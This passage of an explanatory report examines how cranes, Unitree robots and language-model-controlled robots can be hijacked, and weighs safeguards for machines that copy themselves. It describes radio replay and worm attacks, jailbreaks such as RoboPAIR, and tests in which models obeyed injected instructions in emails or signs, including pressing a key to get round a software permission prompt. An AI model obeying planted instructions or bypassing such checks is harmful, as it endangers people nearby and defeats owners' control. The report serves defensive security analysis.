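The operator of a radio-controlled crane presses a button on a handset. A computer in the handset turns the press into a coded signal and transmits it. A receiver on the crane decodes the signal and closes a relay, an electrical switch that sends power to a motor. The signal also carries a pairing code, so the receiver can ignore handsets that belong to other machines.

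A modern robot adds several steps. A command may start in a phone app, pass through the maker's cloud service and reach an onboard computer that works out how to move each joint. The maker can often replace the software on that computer from a distance, and in some robots a language model decides what to do next. An outsider could interfere at four points:

- The radio link: the attacker transmits signals that look the same as the operator's.
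- The onboard software: a flaw lets the attacker run programs on the machine's computer.
- The update or cloud service: the attacker gets altered software installed, or obtains access that only the owner should have.
- The AI controller: the attacker puts words where a language model will read them, and the model follows them.

A radio attack usually gives control of one machine while the attacker's transmitter is in range. A manufacturer's cloud service is a more valuable target because it may connect to every machine the company has sold.

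### Radio controllers for cranes

Much of the evidence on heavy machines' radio links dates from 2019. That year, Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro reported in *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* that they had moved full-sized cranes without the operators' handsets.

For the paper, the team read technical documents from 17 manufacturers and tested 14 devices from seven of them, which Trend Micro described as the most widely deployed makers. News reports disagree about what the number 17 refers to. The construction magazine ENR wrongly wrote that the researchers had tested 17 brands, while Dark Reading (2019) counted some 17 vulnerabilities across the seven makers' products.

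To find test sites, the researchers drove around an area with a radius of ten kilometres. They found more than a dozen construction sites that used such controllers, and eight allowed tests. They also ran tests in factories and transport businesses, and in a laboratory with a toy crane wired to a real controller. They examined five kinds of attack:

- Replay: the attacker records a genuine command and transmits it again later.
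- Command injection: the attacker works out how the signals are built and forges new ones.
- Emergency-stop abuse: the attacker keeps sending the stop signal, so the machine cannot run.
- Malicious re-pairing: the attacker pairs another handset with the machine, which then ignores the operator's.
- Malicious reprogramming: the attacker alters the controller through a computer that its seller or owner uses to configure it.

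Replaying a recorded signal worked on products from all seven makers. Most car keys prevent this with a rolling code, a number that changes with every press, so a recording is already out of date. One maker's crane controllers sent a rolling code, but its receivers didn't check it.

| Maker | Devices tested | Attacks the team confirmed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saga | 2 | All five, in the laboratory | New firmware, October 2018 |
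| Juuko | 1 | All five, in the laboratory | New firmware, October 2020 |
| Telecrane | 1 | Replay and stop abuse on site; reprogramming from documents only | New firmware, October 2018 |
| Hetronic | 3 | Replay and stop abuse, on site | Free new firmware, January 2019 |
| Autec | 5 | Replay and stop abuse, on site | None; the maker no longer supports the product |
| Elca | 1 | Replay and stop abuse, on site | None; the maker no longer supports the product |
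| Circuit Design | 1 | Replay, on site | None; the maker built the product to specification |

The re-pairing result is less certain for Juuko than for Saga. The paper's results list successful re-pairing for both, but its text describes only one vulnerable maker. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a pairing flaw in its Saga notice, *GAIN Electronic Co. Ltd SAGA1-L Series*, but not in its Juuko notice, *SHUN HU Technology JUUKO Industrial Radio Remote Control*. ENR also reported that command injection worked on every maker's product, but the team tried that attack on only two.

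Most worryingly, the team in the field tests could switch a machine back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop button on the handset. During an attack, workers who approached a crane because they trusted that button could have been hurt.

Four of the seven makers issued fixes. The notices for the other two are CISA's *Hetronic Nova-M* and ICS-CERT's *Telecrane F25 Series*. But to install new firmware, someone usually has to climb to the receiver, which may be at the top of a crane, open its case and connect a cable. Andersson and colleagues found one factory crane that nobody had touched since it received its radio control in 2012. A Trend Micro executive told ENR that older equipment would remain in service for 10 to 20 years, so some vulnerable controllers are probably still in use in 2026.

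Andersson and colleagues imagined attackers using these flaws for sabotage, theft or extortion. An extortionist, for example, could cause repeated malfunctions and demand money to stop. They stressed that none of the scenarios came from a real incident, and CISA knew of no public exploits aimed at these flaws. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because such controllers normally keep no logs and a replayed command looks just like a genuine one.

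Distance limits this kind of attack but doesn't prevent it. The team picked up handset signals from up to 300 metres away, and judged that an attacker with a directional antenna and an amplifier could transmit from kilometres away. Even then, the attacker would be interfering with particular machines at a particular site, and no attack in the study spread from one crane to another.

### Flaws that spread between robots

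In 2019 ENR reported, as a hopeful sign, that a newer Liebherr crane remote used standard Bluetooth and did not have the same weaknesses. Six years later, robots from the Chinese company Unitree could be hacked over Bluetooth. The weakness was mainly in the Wi-Fi setup system that Unitree had built on top of Bluetooth, rather than in Bluetooth itself.

The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the first set of flaws, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who knew those keys could pass as an authorised user. A second flaw then let the intruder run programs with full control of the robot.

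Makris and Finisterre called the flaw wormable, meaning that a compromised robot could automatically find and compromise others within Bluetooth range. But the demonstration they published only rebooted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that actual spread would depend on how owners had configured, updated and operated their robots.

The researchers contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July, so they went public. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. By then, police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the police had ignored his attempts to warn them.

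The researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed the second set, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. It affects the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid. According to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), the flaws are present in firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and Laflamme reproduced them on four robots. One flaw was in the robot's own software, and an attacker could reach it over a local network. An attack using the other began over Bluetooth and depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, even if they didn't own the robot.

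Laflamme used only two robots, in the same room, to test whether the attack could spread by itself. The test showed that one G1 EDU could infect another, but not that the infection would spread through a warehouse with walls, radio interference and switched-off robots. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that nobody had confirmed whether other Unitree models had the same flaws.

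Unitree responded much better this time. In July 2026, before Laflamme published anything, it changed the cloud service to check who owned a robot, which stopped the version of the attack he had demonstrated. On 1 September it released firmware that blocks the rest, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), although Laflamme has not checked it. Unitree also paid him a bounty of $5,000, according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), or $6,700 in all, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

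The cloud fix worked quickly because every G1 EDU had its own key. A worm would have had to get a new key from Unitree's service for each robot it reached, so Unitree could stop it by changing that one service. UniPwn used shared keys, so a worm exploiting it would not have needed a new key for each robot.

A hijacked G1 could do damage, though far less than a hijacked bulldozer could. Laflamme warned that an attacker could spy through its cameras and microphones or turn off its collision detection, and that a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) could badly hurt a child it ran into. No one has reported a wormable flaw in an excavator or bulldozer.

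Other attacks work remotely. In a December 2025 talk for CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Shark's robot vacuums had a similar weakness until July 2026. An attacker could extract a digital certificate from one vacuum and use it to send commands to others in the same region of the cloud service. In a single day, the researcher who found the weakness observed about 674,000 vacuums that seemed to support the command feature involved, but he took control only of a second vacuum that he had bought himself.

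Military robots have had basic security flaws too. Armed forces use a robot dog called the Vision 60, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network lock out the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix for either flaw.

A group of robot hackers launched a database on 2 December 2026 that contains 255 records of flaws specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of these flaws over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. Only about half of the 255 had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. The database covers only disclosed flaws, so it can't show what share of all robots are vulnerable.

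Finding such flaws also takes less skill than it used to. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) examined consumer robots, including lawnmowers, window cleaners and powered exoskeletons, and argue that AI tools can now automate attacks that once required deep knowledge of robot software. Mayoral-Vilches founded a company that sells robot security, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but Laflamme, who found UniBLEed, is also an author. The same tools can help manufacturers that use them find flaws before attackers do.

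### Malicious instructions to robots that language models control

An attacker may not need a software flaw if a language model controls the robot. Such a model receives its orders as text, along with a lot of other text that it should consider but not obey. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists several places where an outsider could hide an order: typed messages, writing in view of the camera, speech, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other AI systems. *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that a language model might obey a poster telling it to ignore its safety rules, though the same poster would have no effect on a conventional robot.

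Researchers call this prompt injection and distinguish it from jailbreaking, in which the person giving the orders words them to get around the model's safety training. A hijacker would need jailbreaking only after gaining access to the channel for orders, and only if the model refused an order.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreaking method in which one language model keeps rewording a request until the robot's model complies. In tests, it got robots to block emergency exits, search for weapons and deliberately collide with people. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) notes that methods like this need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target model, which an outsider may not have.

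Defences against jailbreaks often work on one attack and fail on another. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a guardrail called RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the RoboPAIR attack against Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview from 81% to 31%. But an attack called conceptual deception, which describes a harmful act in innocent terms, still succeeded 94% of the time.

The results for prompt injection are at least as bad. Sun and Zhang gave OpenAI's models 36 simulated tasks. In 11 of them, the user's request was harmless, but the model had to read something an attacker had altered, such as an email, a software update notice or the output of the robot's own control software. The attacker's instruction succeeded in nine or ten of the 11 tasks with each of the three models they tested, and at every reasoning setting they tried for GPT-6 Astra. No model refused or asked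 the user for confirmation.

In one of these tasks, an email falsely stated that a joint in the robot's arm could turn only 40 degrees, when the real limit was 320. If the model changed the setting, the arm would stay partly disabled in every later task. In another task, the robot pressed a key on a computer keyboard to approve the installation of malicious software. The computer would have asked for permission if the model had tried to install it directly, but the physical key press got around that check.

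In these success rates, Sun and Zhang counted an attack on the robot's settings as successful once the model had changed them, even if the arm never moved. None of their five trials on a physical arm involved an injected instruction.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) found something similar in a simulated home. In 34 of 40 runs in its second round of tests, the robot followed the injected instruction and failed to finish its own job. It completed both in five runs and stalled in one, and it never resisted. Sometimes the robot returned to its original job too late to finish it. In one set of runs, it put away a plate and a bowl, but the attack had already made it impossible to put away the mug.

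Some tests have used real-world objects. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed misleading signs and tried them on AI systems that land drones, track objects from the air and drive cars, and then on a real robotic vehicle. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes planted text that looks like an ordinary safety notice or sticky note. In its tests, this text succeeded 2.5 times as often as BadRobot, an earlier method based on spoken commands.

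An attacker's notice would hardly stand out among the many on a construction site. It would pose a risk if a contractor had connected a general-purpose model to an excavator, for instance so workers could tell it in plain words where to dig. HEAP's stone planner would not read the notice, and no public account of the Panda bulldozer describes a language model controlling it.

Prompt injection can also give an attacker full control of a robot's onboard computer, as Qu, Xu and Xiao showed by using it on the AI agent in Unitree's robots. The attacker then no longer needs to manipulate the model. Before an attacker has that control, limits on movement that the model cannot change may be a better defence than teaching it to recognise bad instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that limits outside the model reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm from 11% to zero on 92 simulated tasks,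 and a weaker model's from 61% to 13%.

### Infection compared with manufacture

Hijacked machines could become numerous much sooner than self-replicating ones. Going from one machine to 10,000 takes about 13.3 doublings. That is about 6.6 years if each machine takes six months to build a copy, but only about 13 days if the number of infected machines doubles every day.

These figures are invented, and they count different things. Manufacturing adds new machines, while infection changes who controls existing ones. Infection needs no steel, motors or batteries, so a shortage of imported parts cannot slow it. But it cannot take over 10,000 machines unless somebody has already built that many with the same flaw and within reach of one another.

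It also slows down as uninfected machines become harder to find. If there are $K$ vulnerable machines and the infection starts with one, doubling daily at first, the number infected after $t$ days is

$$I(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,2^{-t}}$$

If 10,000 machines are vulnerable, half are infected after 13 days and 99% after 20. This assumes that any machine can infect any other, which Bluetooth does not allow.

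Suppose instead that the 10,000 machines are spread over 1,000 building sites, ten to a site, and the sites are too far apart for a radio signal. The infection fills the first site in three or four days and can then spread further only when someone moves a machine. If each infected site sends one machine a month to a clean site, the number of infected sites doubles monthly, and reaching all 1,000 takes about ten months. That is far slower than 13 days but about eight times as fast as manufacture. An attack through a cloud service would avoid this delay.

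Patching and mixed fleets slow an infection in the same way, by making some of the machines it reaches immune. Let $v$ be the share that are immune, either because their owners have installed a fix or because another company made them. Let $c$ be the share of infected machines that owners clean and patch each day. If every infected machine reaches one new machine a day, the number infected is multiplied each day by

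$$g = 1 + (1 - v) - c$$

The infection shrinks once $c$ is greater than $1 - v$. The table assumes that there are always more machines to reach:

| Immune machines | Infected machines cleaned each day | Daily growth | Time from one machine to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 13 days |
| 50% | None | 50% | 23 days |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 41 days |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 97 days |
| 80% | 25% | −5% | Never |

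So owners can stop an outbreak without protecting every machine, but only if they notice it. Cleaning infected robots could also be difficult. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an intruder could secretly stop a Unitree robot from accepting new firmware.

Different kinds of robot may also share a single security flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) explains that all Unitree's models, which include robot dogs and humanoids, use software descended from the same code. The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2025-60017 Detail* (2025), lists a single flaw in all four models that UniPwn affected. Excavators of different brands could share a flaw too, since Gravis Robotics sells one software system for several makers' machines. There is no evidence that this software has a wormable flaw, but if a shared system like it did, owning several brands of excavator would give little protection.

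An attacker who infected ten thousand excavators would still find it hard to use them to build barriers or flatten houses. The machines would be scattered over many sites, each with its own layout, and people on the ground could cut their fuel or power. Extortion would be simpler, because the attacker would only have to disable the machines and demand payment to release them.

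## Engineering safeguards

Most of the hijackings that researchers have demonstrated would fail against a machine that reliably checked where its orders and software came from. These checks use ordinary computer security methods, and they do little to restrain an owner who means to do harm. Safeguards against runaway copying are separate ideas, which nobody has tested on a machine that makes its own parts because no such machine exists.

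### Checking orders and software

Radio controllers for cranes usually recognise a handset by a fixed pairing code. Some also require a passcode, or read an electronic badge that unlocks advanced functions for trained staff. Andersson and colleagues point out that makers added these features to prevent accidents, so any protection against attackers is a side effect. Anyone who learns the pairing code can impersonate the operator completely, and a thief can steal or clone a badge.

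An authenticated command carries proof that it came from someone who holds a secret key. The handset takes the command $m$, a counter $n$ that rises with every press, and the key $k$, and calculates a short tag:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m, n)$$

MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver has the same key as the sender and repeats the calculation. It moves the machine only if its tag matches the one sent and the counter $n$ is higher than the last value it accepted. A replayed recording fails because its counter is out of date, and a forger without the key has to guess the tag. With a 64-bit tag, an attacker who sent 100 guesses a second would need billions of years on average to succeed.

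Most of the evidence for authentication comes from machines that lacked it or implemented it badly, such as the crane controllers that accepted commands Trend Micro had recorded and replayed. When machines do use keys, attackers try to obtain them, as with the Unitree robots, which all shared the same keys. A valid tag also shows only who sent a command, so if a planted notice misleads a language model that controls an excavator, the model's commands to the motors will still carry valid tags.

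Signed updates protect the software in a similar way, but with a pair of keys. The maker signs each new version with a private key that it keeps secret. Every machine carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. The machine refuses software with a bad signature, and ideally it checks every time it starts as well as when it installs an update. An attacker who takes one machine apart therefore doesn't get the key needed to sign software for the rest.

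An attacker who stole the private key could control all of the machines. He could also reinstall an old, signed version with a known flaw, unless the machine blocks downgrades. Dealers and installers set up crane controllers for each customer, and some makers let customers reprogram them; Telecrane's Italian business was selling a tablet with the programming software already installed. Signing the maker's software doesn't stop an attacker from breaking into a computer used for this programming and changing the controller's settings.

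### Stopping a machine

A stop button is most reliable when it is wired to cut the power without going through software. Brakes and valves then have to lock by themselves when the power goes off, or an excavator holding a boulder would drop it. The stop button on the robot dog that a language model kept on patrol worked through software the model could change.

Emergency stops sent by radio are weaker. Andersson and colleagues found no sign, in the controllers they analysed, that makers had encoded "start" and "emergency stop" more robustly than an ordinary movement command. This helps explain how the researchers could restart a crane after its operator had stopped it.

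A machine that runs only while it keeps receiving an authenticated signal is safer than one that runs until told to stop, because losing contact shuts it down. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, automatic factories go on using up the country's minerals after a war because nobody can get through to tell them it has ended. Lackner proposed shutting down his desert colony by radio signal, but a machine that missed the signal would also keep running. Requiring a signal to run does, however, let anyone with a jammer halt a building site.

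A stop button is also useless unless someone can reach it and wants to press it. In Granby, an undersheriff climbed onto Marvin Heemeyer's armoured bulldozer but could not stop it, because the controls were under the armour with Heemeyer.

### Limits on place, force and speed

A geofence stops the machine when its satellite position reaches a stored boundary. False satellite signals can defeat it by making the machine calculate the wrong position. Some crane controllers instead require the handset to stay within range of an infrared link as well as the radio. This forces an attacker to come closer, unless they work out how to imitate the infrared signal.

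A geofence does not prevent misuse by whoever sets its boundary. An army can draw one around a village it wants to flatten, just as a contractor can draw one around a building site to keep an excavator off the road.

Limits on speed and force work better as safeguards for small robots than for construction machines. A moving machine's kinetic energy is $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$. At a walking pace of five kilometres an hour, Unitree's 41-kilogram humanoid has about 40 joules and a 12-tonne excavator has about 11,600. Slowing the excavator to one kilometre an hour leaves about 460 joules, still nearly 12 times as much as the humanoid, and its hydraulics can still break concrete. A lower limit on their force would make the excavator safer but would also prevent it from doing its job.

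Making a robot slow down when a sensor detects a person is still worthwhile, because it gives the person time to move. Separate hardware should enforce this speed limit, since an intruder could turn off the G1's collision detection through software. Similarly, AI controllers did less harm in simulated tests when the limits were outside the language model. But people can still use slow machines to coerce others, because a trench closes a road completely even if it takes two days to dig instead of a morning.

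### Seals and records

Tamper detection can be as simple as a switch that erases the secret keys when someone opens the controller's case. This stops a thief from copying the keys, but not from replacing the controller. Constant vibration can also set off a false alarm and disable a working machine.

Logs don't prevent anything directly, but they can show who gave an order. To make a log hard to falsify, the machine adds a fingerprint to each entry $e_i$, calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

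$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number that changes unpredictably if the data changes. Altering one old entry changes every later fingerprint. An outside body that holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. Without an outside copy, the owner can rewrite the whole chain or delete it.

The log may be the most useful of these safeguards for an armed force, but it would restrain commanders only if someone outside their command could read it.

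### What the standards cover

The main safety standard for these machines is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed as current in 2024. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines but not remote control, which falls under ISO 15817.

The ISO standard's requirements are well suited to accidents. They cover a system that stops every machine, a remote stop, permission to enter the area where autonomous machines work, and incident recording. ISO lists misclassifying an object as one of the perception failures, as an excavator would if it mistook an occupied ruin for a heap of rubble.

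The standard mostly leaves out deliberate misuse. It deals with the added hazards of autonomous machines "when used as intended", which excludes an owner ordering a machine to wall off a village. It covers intruders to some extent, in one subsection on cyber security and another on permissions and security, but the cyber security subsection takes up less than one of the standard's 47 pages.

ISO's *Agricultural machinery, tractors, and earth-moving machinery* (2025) is the draft of ISO 24882, a more detailed standard on hacking. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and CEN, the European standards body, lists July 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft sets out a risk assessment in which the manufacturer rates the likelihood and impact of each threat. It then sets technical requirements, including secure updates, checks that software is genuine and unaltered, logs of permitted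 and refused access, and detection of unusual behaviour.

That would address many of the faults in the cranes Trend Micro tested and in Unitree's robots, at least in new machines. It won't restrain owners, because a cybersecurity standard is meant to keep the owner in control.

### Instructions from outside

In von Neumann's and NASA's designs, self-replicating machines carry a complete set of plans on board. Freitas and Merkle point out that this was a choice. The 1980 NASA study noted that workers on Earth could supply the lunar factory's instructions and control it remotely.

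In the broadcast architecture, one central computer holds the plans and transmits simple commands to many constructors, which carry out each command as it arrives. Drexler described the idea for molecular machines in 1992, with pressure pulses as the signal. *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* credits Merkle (1996) with a controller that is only a receiver. In living cells, the nucleus similarly sends out chemical copies of its instructions, and up to ten million ribosomes build proteins from them.

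Freitas and Merkle call this design "inherently safe" because a constructor can't do anything without a signal. MIT's 2024 assembler gives their claim some support, since it can't copy itself without its central computer.

Rubble makes the method harder to use. One broadcast can direct a thousand constructors only if they all have the same parts in the same places, and no two heaps of concrete are alike. A rubble-building robot therefore needs its own scanner and planning software. The designer could keep those on board and broadcast only the instructions for making a copy, but the robot would then have a powerful computer with plenty of memory. If someone altered its software to record the broadcast, it could follow the instructions later without the transmitter. The label "inherently safe" therefore fits a rubble-building robot much less well than it fits a molecular constructor that can't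 store a plan.

### Parts that only people can supply

The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology grew out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. According to Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, one rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. One way to ensure this is "absolute dependence" on an artificial fuel or on artificial "vitamins", which are ingredients not found in nature. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps a bit too cautious, but added that people could relax them later.

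The most detailed plan for withholding materials concerns the Moon. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose several layers of defence for a lunar replicator, modelled on the Royal Navy's layered air defences. Two of the layers are supplies that people can cut off:

- Salt from Earth: the Moon has very little sodium and chlorine. Without them the machines could not make certain magnets, and therefore motors, or silicone plastics and oils.
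- Metals from asteroid debris: tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from a central supply near the lunar south pole. Without them the machines would also lose tool steel and parts of their electronics.

This gives people on Earth one switch and people on the Moon another. But each switch works only where the thing withheld is scarce. Ellery and Eiben say that withholding salt would not work on Mars. It would not work on Earth either, where the obvious things to withhold are computer chips. But chips are not scarce in a ruined city, because cars, lifts and washing machines contain them, although turning salvaged chips into a working controller would take skill.

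Every self-copying robot in a laboratory already depends on parts that people make, so this dependence is the one replication safeguard in daily use, if only by default. It prevents new copies but does not stop existing machines.

To remove the danger earlier in the design, Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued in a 2004 paper that manufacturing systems don't need to be able to move about, use natural resources or mutate step by step (abstract in Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*). This is sound advice for a factory, but a rubble-building replicator needs the first two abilities, because it has to travel to its material and use what it finds. Its designers would have to rely on restricting parts and instructions instead.

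### One production site

Another approach lets designs vary freely but allows only one place to build them. Ellery and Eiben describe EvoSphere, Eiben's scheme in which a "birth clinic" builds each robot, a nursery trains it, and a test arena shows whether it is good enough to reproduce. Software can combine the digital genomes of any two robots, but only the clinic can build their offspring. Closing the clinic ends reproduction, but robots that have already left it keep operating.

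Eiben and his co-authors recommended central reproduction again in 2021 to keep people in charge of evolving robots. But Ellery and Eiben rejected it for the Moon, because a single factory can't multiply, and multiplying was the reason to send a self-replicating machine.

Giving up replication in the field is a much smaller sacrifice on Earth than in space, because roads, ports and factories already exist. A central plant could deliver rubble-building robots to a disaster area long before a few robots sent there had copied themselves. Of these safeguards, it probably reduces the usefulness of construction machines the least.

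### A limit on generations

Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, because the caps at the ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, shorten with each division. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a mechanical version of this limit. The machine's instructions are stored in a memory made of small magnetic rings, with a tail of blank memory cells attached. Before copying itself, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail, then gives its offspring a tail of the same reduced length, so copying stops when the tail runs out.

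If each machine makes $r$ offspring per generation, one machine and its descendants number

$$P = (1+r)^i$$

after $i$ generations. To hold the population to roughly 1.5 million, Ellery allows 13 generations with two offspring each, since $3^{13}$ is about 1.6 million. With one offspring each, it would take 20 or 21 generations. In the invented example of ten machines that double every six months, a limit of five generations would end growth at 320 machines after two and a half years.

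Ellery's own concern is that the counter could fail. Making two offspring per generation requires a second counter, and if it sticks, the machine keeps producing offspring, much as a cancer cell keeps dividing. Some failure is likely in a large population. If one copy in a million had a counter that never ran down, a population that grew to 1.6 million would have about an 80% chance of containing at least one such machine, and its descendants would have no limit.

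As a last defence, Ellery suggests giving each machine a computer virus that would disable its neural networks if it began building a third offspring. This would guard against a fault in the counter, but a hijacker who found a way to trigger the virus could disable machines that were working properly.

### Instructions that fail when altered

The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. With some ciphers, changing one encrypted bit changes only one bit of the decoded blueprint, which is the kind of small mutation the rule is meant to prevent. The designer therefore needs a cipher that scrambles the whole blueprint when a single bit is wrong.

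Ellery and Eiben prefer to repair errors. Their machine would carry perhaps five copies of its instructions and take a majority vote, alongside the error-correcting codes that spacecraft use. If each copy has a given bit wrong with a small probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is about

$$10p^3$$

If $p$ is one in a million, that is one in $10^{17}$. The two methods work well together because the vote repairs most errors and the encryption turns any that remain into nonsense.

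Encrypting the blueprint and storing it in five places are both meant to guard against accidents. Someone who holds the key can write a new blueprint, encrypt it correctly and put it in all five places. A digital signature protects better against outsiders, because a machine can check it without holding the key that creates it.

Ellery and Eiben would also stop the machines from transmitting to one another, which would block a worm as well as evolution. They would fix the weights of the machines' neural networks so that the machines could not learn anything new. This is difficult in practice because the machines would 3D-print the neural circuits, and prints vary slightly, so each circuit needs some adjustment afterwards. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone can safely allow learning and evolution while steering them, and warn that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates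 an illusion of control.

### How the safeguards perform

| Safeguard | Owner turns the machine to harm | Outsider adapts or hijacks it | Machine departs from its purpose unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | No effect; the owner has the keys | Block forged and replayed orders, but not a replacement computer | No effect; the orders are genuine |
| Signed updates | Help only if the maker refuses to sign | Block altered software unless the signing key leaks | Can deliver a correction, but don't detect mistakes |
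| Emergency stop | Helps only if other people can reach it | Strong if wired, weak if it relies on an insecure radio link | Strong if somebody notices in time |
| Geographic limits | No effect; the owner draws the boundary | Some effect, though false satellite signals may defeat them | Keep a mistake inside the boundary |
| Limits on force and speed | Slow the work down | Help if an intruder can't switch them off | Reduce injuries |
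| Tamper detection and logs | Provide evidence if an outsider holds a copy | Protect keys and may reveal an intrusion | Help to find the cause |
| Broadcast instructions | No effect if the owner runs the transmitter | Offer a hijacker one point of control | End copying when the signal ends, unless the machine has stored it |
| Withheld parts | Limit numbers if someone else supplies the parts | Limit new machines but not the hijacking of old ones | Limit copying |
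| One production site | Limits numbers if someone else runs the site | Easier to guard, but a single target | Allows people to end copying |
| Generation limit | No effect if the owner can reset it | Little effect on someone who can replace the counter | Limits copying unless the counter fails |
| Instructions that fail when altered | No effect; the owner can issue new ones | Help if the outsider lacks the key | Block most mutations, but not design faults |

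The owner is the hardest of the three to restrain. Every effective safeguard in that column depends on someone else holding something the owner needs, whether a part, a signature or a copy of the log. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *ISO 24882* gives the example of a dealership that remotely disabled John Deere tractors in 2022 after Russian forces seized them in Ukraine.

### Where the safeguards conflict

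A dealer who can remotely disable stolen tractors can also disable a farmer's own tractor, and so can anyone who breaks into the dealer's system. The maker's control restrains a bad owner only if the maker is willing to use it and its government doesn't object. An army is unlikely to buy bulldozers that a foreign company can turn off.

Broadcast control has a similar problem on a larger scale. Freitas and Merkle list it as an advantage that an operator can quickly redirect the constructors to build something new, but a hijacker could do the same. In the earlier example, a worm needed 13 days to spread from one robot to 10,000, whereas somebody who seized the transmitter for 10,000 constructors would control all of them at once. Requiring two people in different places to approve each set of instructions would make that harder, but it would also delay every legitimate change, including urgent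 corrections.

The alternative to a single source of control is to spread control among the machines. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that local control is more robust and adaptable, but they think a single source is probably preferable for safety. That is reasonable if the main fear is runaway copying. For today's machines, however, hijacking is the more immediate danger, and a single source of control would be a hijacker's best target.

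Preventing machines from transmitting stops a worm from spreading between them by radio, but a machine that can only receive can't report a fault or send its log to an outside body.

Freitas and Merkle concede that a safe version of a technology doesn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, also acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most embedded controls. He proposes defensive systems, modelled on the immune system, to find and deactivate rogue machines, but admits that someone could reprogram these defences to attack what they were protecting. Ordinary police work would probably do better against excavators, since a 12-tonne replicator is easy to find.

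### A rubble builder with a coded controller

Suppose a company develops a 12-tonne machine that can build walls from rubble and make another machine like itself. To isolate the effect of one safeguard, assume generously that it can make or salvage everything except its controller, a sealed computer that only people can supply. An independent office issues the controllers as follows:

1. A machine finishes a new body and reports its serial number.
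2. An inspector visits, compares the body with the approved design and looks at what the machines on the site are building.
3. The office codes a controller for that body and that site, with an expiry date six months away, and signs the code.
4. The inspector installs the controller. The electronics that drive the motors and hydraulic valves obey only commands carrying that controller's tag.
5. The parent may then start another body.

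Without the last step, a parent robot waiting for controllers could keep turning rubble into bodies that will never move.

If the company starts with ten machines that double every six months, and the office issues at most five controllers a month, the population grows by a steady five machines a month after about 13 months. After five years there are roughly 280 machines, compared with 10,240 without the limit. If the office stops issuing controllers after two years, the population stays at about 100. Those machines keep working until their codes expire, so the office can end the project within six months by refusing to renew the codes.

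This would prevent runaway copying even if every other check failed, because the machines could build more bodies but not the controllers to run them. It would also slow the spread of a variant that copied itself faster, provided that the inspector rejected bodies that didn't match the design. If the office supplied controllers in the order that bodies were finished, the faster variant would get more than its share.

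But the company could do harm with far fewer than 280 machines. Ten with valid controllers could close every road into a village in the first week, without copying themselves. Refusing to renew their codes would come up to six months too late. The office could require daily renewal by radio, but then anyone who captured its transmitter could halt every machine and demand payment. And if a government owns the machines and also runs the office, the arrangement doesn't restrain it.

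Hijacking would still be possible. All the controllers would presumably run the same software, so one wormable flaw could expose the entire population. Stealing the office's signing key would be of limited use on its own, because the thief would also need a supply of sealed controllers.

An outsider with engineering skills might bypass the controller. Gravis Robotics and Israel Aerospace Industries both sell equipment that lets a computer operate another company's machine. The outsider could likewise replace the controller and the coded electronics, then build as many more machines as he could buy parts for. The machines could not do this by themselves, because they can't make the chips.

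## Laws, export controls and proposed rules

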